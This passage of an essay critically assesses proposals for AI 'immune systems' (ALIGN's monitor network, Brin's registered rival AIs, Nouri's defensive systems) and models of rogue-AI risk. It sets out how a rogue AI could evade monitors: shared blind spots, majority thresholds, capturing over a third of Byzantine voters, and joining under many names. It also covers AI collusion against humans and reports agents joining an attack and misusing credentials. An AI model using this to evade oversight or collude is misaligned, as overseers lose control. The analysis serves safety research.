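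A more varied population might have developed better norms. But ALIGN doesn't explain why norms that keep an AI society stable would also protect people outside it. The immune comparison doesn't explain this either, because natural selection shaped how T cells learn tolerance, and no comparable process has eliminated AI societies that harmed people.

Yamakawa acknowledges that an immune system plainly serves its body, but that it remains an open question whom an AI society's defences would serve and who would set their criteria. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) similarly accepts that humanity may not find the emerging standards acceptable. It proposes work to improve the odds, but says this work would not amount to control. ALIGN is candid about this, but its plan lacks the main thing people would want from such a defence, which is assurance that it would protect them. The defences could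 end up protecting the society of AIs instead.

### How much extra monitors help

ALIGN argues that a clever rogue AI might deceive one monitor but would find it exponentially harder to deceive all of them. Yamakawa adds that the difficulty multiplies only to the extent that the monitors detect deception independently.

Suppose five monitors each miss 30 per cent of rogue behaviour. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the same case is 0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that they share a blind spot covering 10 per cent of cases. Each monitor still misses 30 per cent overall, because it also misses two-ninths of the other cases. The chance that all five miss a case is then

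0.10 + 0.90 × (2/9)^5 ≈ 0.1005,

or about 10 per cent, which is some forty times as high. Doubling the number of monitors to ten would hardly change it. The real figure could be worse still, because a rogue that found the blind spot would choose to operate there. Measurements of how often language models make the same mistakes suggest that such blind spots are common.

The calculation also assumes that one alarm is enough to trigger a response. In Yamakawa's description, the network acts only when enough monitors flag the same agent. That is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it gives up much of the benefit. The table compares the two rules, assuming that each monitor independently flags 1 per cent of harmless cases:

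| Alarms needed | Rogue cases missed, independent errors | Rogue cases missed, shared blind spot | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.24% | 10% | 4.9% |
| Three of five | 16% | 17% | 0.001% |

With a majority rule, a rogue AI only has to deceive three of the five monitors. ALIGN could let one alarm slow an agent down but require several to shut it off.

### When some of the monitors lie

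A compromised monitor can do more damage than one that only misses threats. It can report a rogue as harmless, accuse an innocent agent, or send conflicting reports to other monitors. Byzantine fault tolerance lets a network reach a correct joint decision even when some members send false information or malfunction. ALIGN's Regional Hubs would rely on a protocol of this kind called Lightning BFT.

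In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed that a network needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. A network of 1,200 monitors can therefore tolerate at most 399 faulty ones.

The reason is easiest to see when messages can arrive late. Up to f of the n members may never answer, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from n − f members. With 1,200 members, 399 of them faulty, that means 801 votes. Any two groups of 801 share at least 402 members, so at least three of the shared members are honest. An honest member won't vote both ways, so the two groups can't reach opposite decisions. With 400 faulty members, the network must be able to decide on 800 votes. Two groups of 800 might share only 400 members, and if all of those are faulty, they could vote both ways. One group could then vote to isolate an agent while the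 other voted to leave it alone.

Digital signatures can relax this limit if every message is guaranteed to arrive within a known time, which is hard to ensure on the internet. ALIGN does not state how many compromised monitors its protocol could tolerate.

A one-third margin is generous against unrelated breakdowns, but a weakness shared by many monitors could exceed it. If 40 per cent of the 1,200 monitors ran on one model and a rogue found a way to control that model, the rogue would control 480 monitors, which is above the one-third limit of 400. Such a network also could not have tolerated the attack on Hugging Face, which roughly 700 of the about 1,200 agents on the board joined.

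A rogue could also try to join the network under many names. If 800 honest monitors admitted 400 of its copies, they could no longer be sure of reaching agreement, so someone has to control admission. Even with fewer copies, the protocol ensures only that the honest monitors agree. If they all share the same blind spot, they can agree that a rogue is harmless.

### Brin's registered rivals

The novelist David Brin, who trained as a physicist, centres his own plan on identity. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), he writes that people tend to imagine powerful AI in one of three forms: as the property of a few governments and corporations, as a formless thing that copies itself everywhere, or as a single all-powerful system. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He would instead encourage AIs to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength.

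Each of the more capable AIs would have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a record kept in one identifiable piece of hardware. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but anyone dealing with it could check the record, like a driving licence. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with an AI that failed the check. Less capable AIs would need a registered AI to vouch for them.

The registered AIs would then compete to expose one another's misconduct in return for rewards such as memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin thinks that only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, and that this rivalry could keep working as they became more intelligent. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) adds that AIs which grew larger and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, to keep the competition fair.

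Brin uses some biological comparisons, likening generative AI to an invasive species, but he mainly wants to copy courts, markets, science, democracy and sport, in which rivals expose each other's cheating under common rules. Brin (2026), an essay for a report on resilience in the age of AI, again uses lawyers, businesses and scientists as examples. Such institutions have an advantage over the natural analogies because they already deal with opponents who plan and lie.

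Brin's plan also needs some central authority. When a reader commented that competitive games need "rules and referees", Brin agreed. Lawyers restrain one another partly because judges, backed by the police, can punish them. Brin deliberately leaves the design of courts for AIs to others. Someone would also have to keep the AIs roughly equal, perhaps by making a successful one split. That referee would need power over the strongest AI in the world.

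An AI that gains processing power whenever it stops something bad may benefit from letting a small offence become a large one, or from tempting another AI to commit one. Some rat hunters in Hanoi similarly bred rats to collect the bounty on them.

### Nouri's defensive AI

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ali Nouri proposes a more limited job for the guards. He wants the US government to support specialised systems that protect particular places, mostly against people who misuse AI. One might watch an electricity grid for signs of sabotage. Another might compare orders for synthetic DNA with known pathogens and stop production if it found a match. Banks already use similar software to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

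Nouri proposes that the US government fund research through bodies such as DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the Energy Department's laboratories. Government and industry would then set standards and test the products together, and small utilities, schools and local governments would get help installing them. He wants the engineers and scientists who run the threatened systems to help design the defences. He also wants outside teams to try to break the defenders, which would handle sensitive data deep inside critical infrastructure.

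Nouri proposes ordinary security, paid for largely by the public, though he describes it in the language of immunity. His defenders would work only where the owner had installed them, so unlike Welchia, they would not enter other people's computers. They would have a known task and someone responsible for them. The government could pay for them even in years with few incidents, which solves a problem that Brin handles with bounties and ALIGN mostly leaves open.

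Nouri's plan has limited coverage, since a guard in a DNA laboratory does nothing to stop a rogue agent that is copying itself between rented servers. A government seal of approval could also lead thousands of organisations to install the same product, recreating the monoculture that made the CrowdStrike outage so large. Of the three plans, Nouri's is the closest to something that already works, but it offers the least evidence that the world could manage without central authorities.

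### How strong the coalition has to be

Brin wants his AIs to be roughly equal in strength, and a simple model shows how important that is. In *“Redundant” AI alignment*, the blogger quevivasbien imagines that someone has worked out how to make an AI serve any given person. People then create many such AIs, each serving a different person, hoping that if one goes out of control, the others can shut it down.

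If the other AIs pool their strength perfectly, a rogue AI wins only if it is stronger than all of them combined. Against four AIs of strength 1, a rogue of strength 3 loses and one of strength 5 wins. If they can't pool their strength at all, the strongest AI can always escape. The danger is then the chance that the strongest AI goes rogue, and adding more AIs doesn't reduce it.

Real cooperation would fall somewhere in between. The model gives the combined strength of M defenders as

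a × M^(−c) × (the sum of their strengths),

where c is the cost of working together and a measures whether catching a rogue is easier than escaping. With c at 0 and a at 1, four defenders of strength 1 have a combined strength of 4. If c rises to 0.5, it falls to 2, and the rogue of strength 3 now wins. If escaping is also easier than catching, so that a is 0.5, their strength falls to 1, no more than a single defender would have had in a fair contest.

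To estimate the risk, quevivasbien assumed that each AI had on average a 5 per cent chance of going rogue, that cooperation was costly, and that rogues probably had an advantage. In an early period, when the AIs had similar abilities, the risk of catastrophe was very likely below 15 per cent with ten AIs, and 1 per cent or less with 200. Later, when their abilities differed more, the risk was still quite likely to be above 10 per cent, even with 200 AIs.

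The change comes from compound growth. If each improvement multiplies an AI's ability instead of adding a fixed amount, small differences in luck grow into large gaps. In the early period, an AI one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as capable as the median AI. In the later period, it is about 24 times as capable, so many ordinary AIs may add little to the defence. The percentages depend heavily on guesses, as the post acknowledges, but they suggest that having many AIs protects best while the leading systems are close in ability.

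The model also assumes that every AI except the rogue will oppose it. If one of the four defenders of strength 1 joins the rogue of strength 3, the rogues win with a combined strength of 4 against 3.

### Whether AIs would combine against people

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that the natural outcome of a world with 20 superintelligences that want different things is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Bayesian Investor summarises the worry as the possibility that they might cooperate so well that they would function as a single AI.

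Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the AIs can all do better by making a deal than by fighting, even if their goals differ. Each could study the others closely enough to predict whether they would keep their promises. People couldn't make such predictions, so they would be poor partners and be left out of the deal.

Brin finds it revealing that people expect AIs to conspire. In a remark that a reader quoted on his blog, he asked them, "Because that's what YOU would do, if given a chance?" In a 2023 post, he grants that some AIs will try to cheat, but hopes that intelligent beings will see that open competition produced the most inventive civilisation in history and will want to keep it. In a later blog post, Brin (2026) adds that AIs will notice the apparent absence of alien civilisations. They may conclude that concentrated power usually leads to stagnation, and deliberately maintain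 a variety of AIs that can check one another.

The first part of this reply has some force, since Yudkowsky has not proved that a conspiracy must happen. The rest depends on AIs caring about inventiveness as Brin does. The silence of the universe has many other possible explanations, including that life is rare. Even an AI that valued competition among AIs might see no need to include people in it.

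Brin's rewards offer a better answer, because they give each AI a reason to betray a conspiracy. Suppose 20 AIs have a 50 per cent chance of seizing everything and would divide it equally. Each can expect 2.5 per cent of the total. An AI that already held a secure share worth more than that would lose by joining, and so would one that trusted people to give it more for informing. The risk of being shut down if the plot failed would make joining even less attractive. A conspirator would also have to worry that its partners might turn on it after overthrowing humanity.

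But these figures can easily change. If the AIs were confident of winning, each would expect 5 per cent. People would also have to make a believable promise to an AI that might soon be much more powerful than they are. The agents on the message board cooperated without any promise of a share, and some gave up their own chance of success for the group. Copies of one model may not need a bargain to cooperate.

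Drexler, who proposed the active shields, discussed this question with Yudkowsky online. He thought that dismissing a promising approach because AIs might collude required something like a theorem, and that Yudkowsky had offered only general remarks about smart beings. He also questioned whether the AIs needed plans of their own. People could instead use systems that each perform a limited task, such as designing equipment or searching a plan for weaknesses. These systems could help people build strong physical defences before a rogue AI appeared, so that it could achieve little whatever it planned.

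Yudkowsky conceded that developers might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating with one another, but he worried that someone would build much stronger ones soon afterwards. He also thought that training AIs to spy on each other was a dangerous way to begin, because it would teach them to reason about minds and deception. This is a serious drawback of every plan in which AIs police one another, including ALIGN's, because an AI must learn how agents would hide collusion in order to detect it well.

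The dispute is largely about timing. If the weaker systems could build lasting defences before the stronger ones arrived, it might not matter much whether the stronger ones would try to conspire.

### The privileged position of immune cells

Even willing and honest defenders would need the rest of the world to let them work. A debate on this began in 2026 under *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post by eggsyntax on how AI agents could spread without copying a model. An agent built with OpenClaw, a popular free program, consists mainly of about 50 kilobytes of text files. For its reasoning, it sends requests to a language model that runs elsewhere. To reproduce, it only has to copy the files to another server and start the program there.

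In the post, the likely harm resembles that of computer viruses and consists mainly of scams, spam and wasted computing power. Companies could stop such an agent by shutting down its server, refusing its requests to a model or blocking its access to money. But an agent could move to another host or switch to a model that anyone can download. The agents that spread best would leave the most copies, so the population could become harder to remove over time.

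One commenter suggested that because anyone can start an agent that copies itself, it should be easy to release defensive ones as an immune system. The commenter added that a defender can't read another agent's files and has to judge it by its behaviour, and only the companies that supply the servers and models see much of that. The signs they would see, such as new servers and automatically created accounts, also appear in legitimate business.

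Another participant doubted that the analogy held at all. The body recognises its immune cells and gives them access to its tissues, whereas a server would treat a defensive agent like any other unknown program. The agent would also have to use some of its resources for useful work, so one that only copied itself would tend to outcompete it. Defensive agents that reproduced might also become harmful, as immune cells sometimes become leukaemias.

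The participants also discussed how people could give defenders a privileged position. A password would eventually leak, so a recognised organisation could instead use a cryptographic key to sign each defensive agent for a limited period, and the agent would shut itself down at the end of it. Alternatively, a defender might prove that it was running on a security agency's own computers. A simpler suggestion was for people to supply the defenders with money and computing power while cutting off the rogues.

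A signed credential might have helped Hugging Face's staff when the safety filters on commercial models blocked their investigation. But OpenAI's agents had used credentials they had no right to. A stolen credential for a defensive agent would be even more useful, because it would give access to every system that trusted the defenders.

AI defenders would get their privileged position from the companies that run the servers and models, or from governments that ordered those companies to cooperate, whereas immune cells get theirs from shared descent and a long history of selection. Whoever issued the defenders' credentials could also withdraw them, and would in effect decide which AIs counted as part of the immune system.
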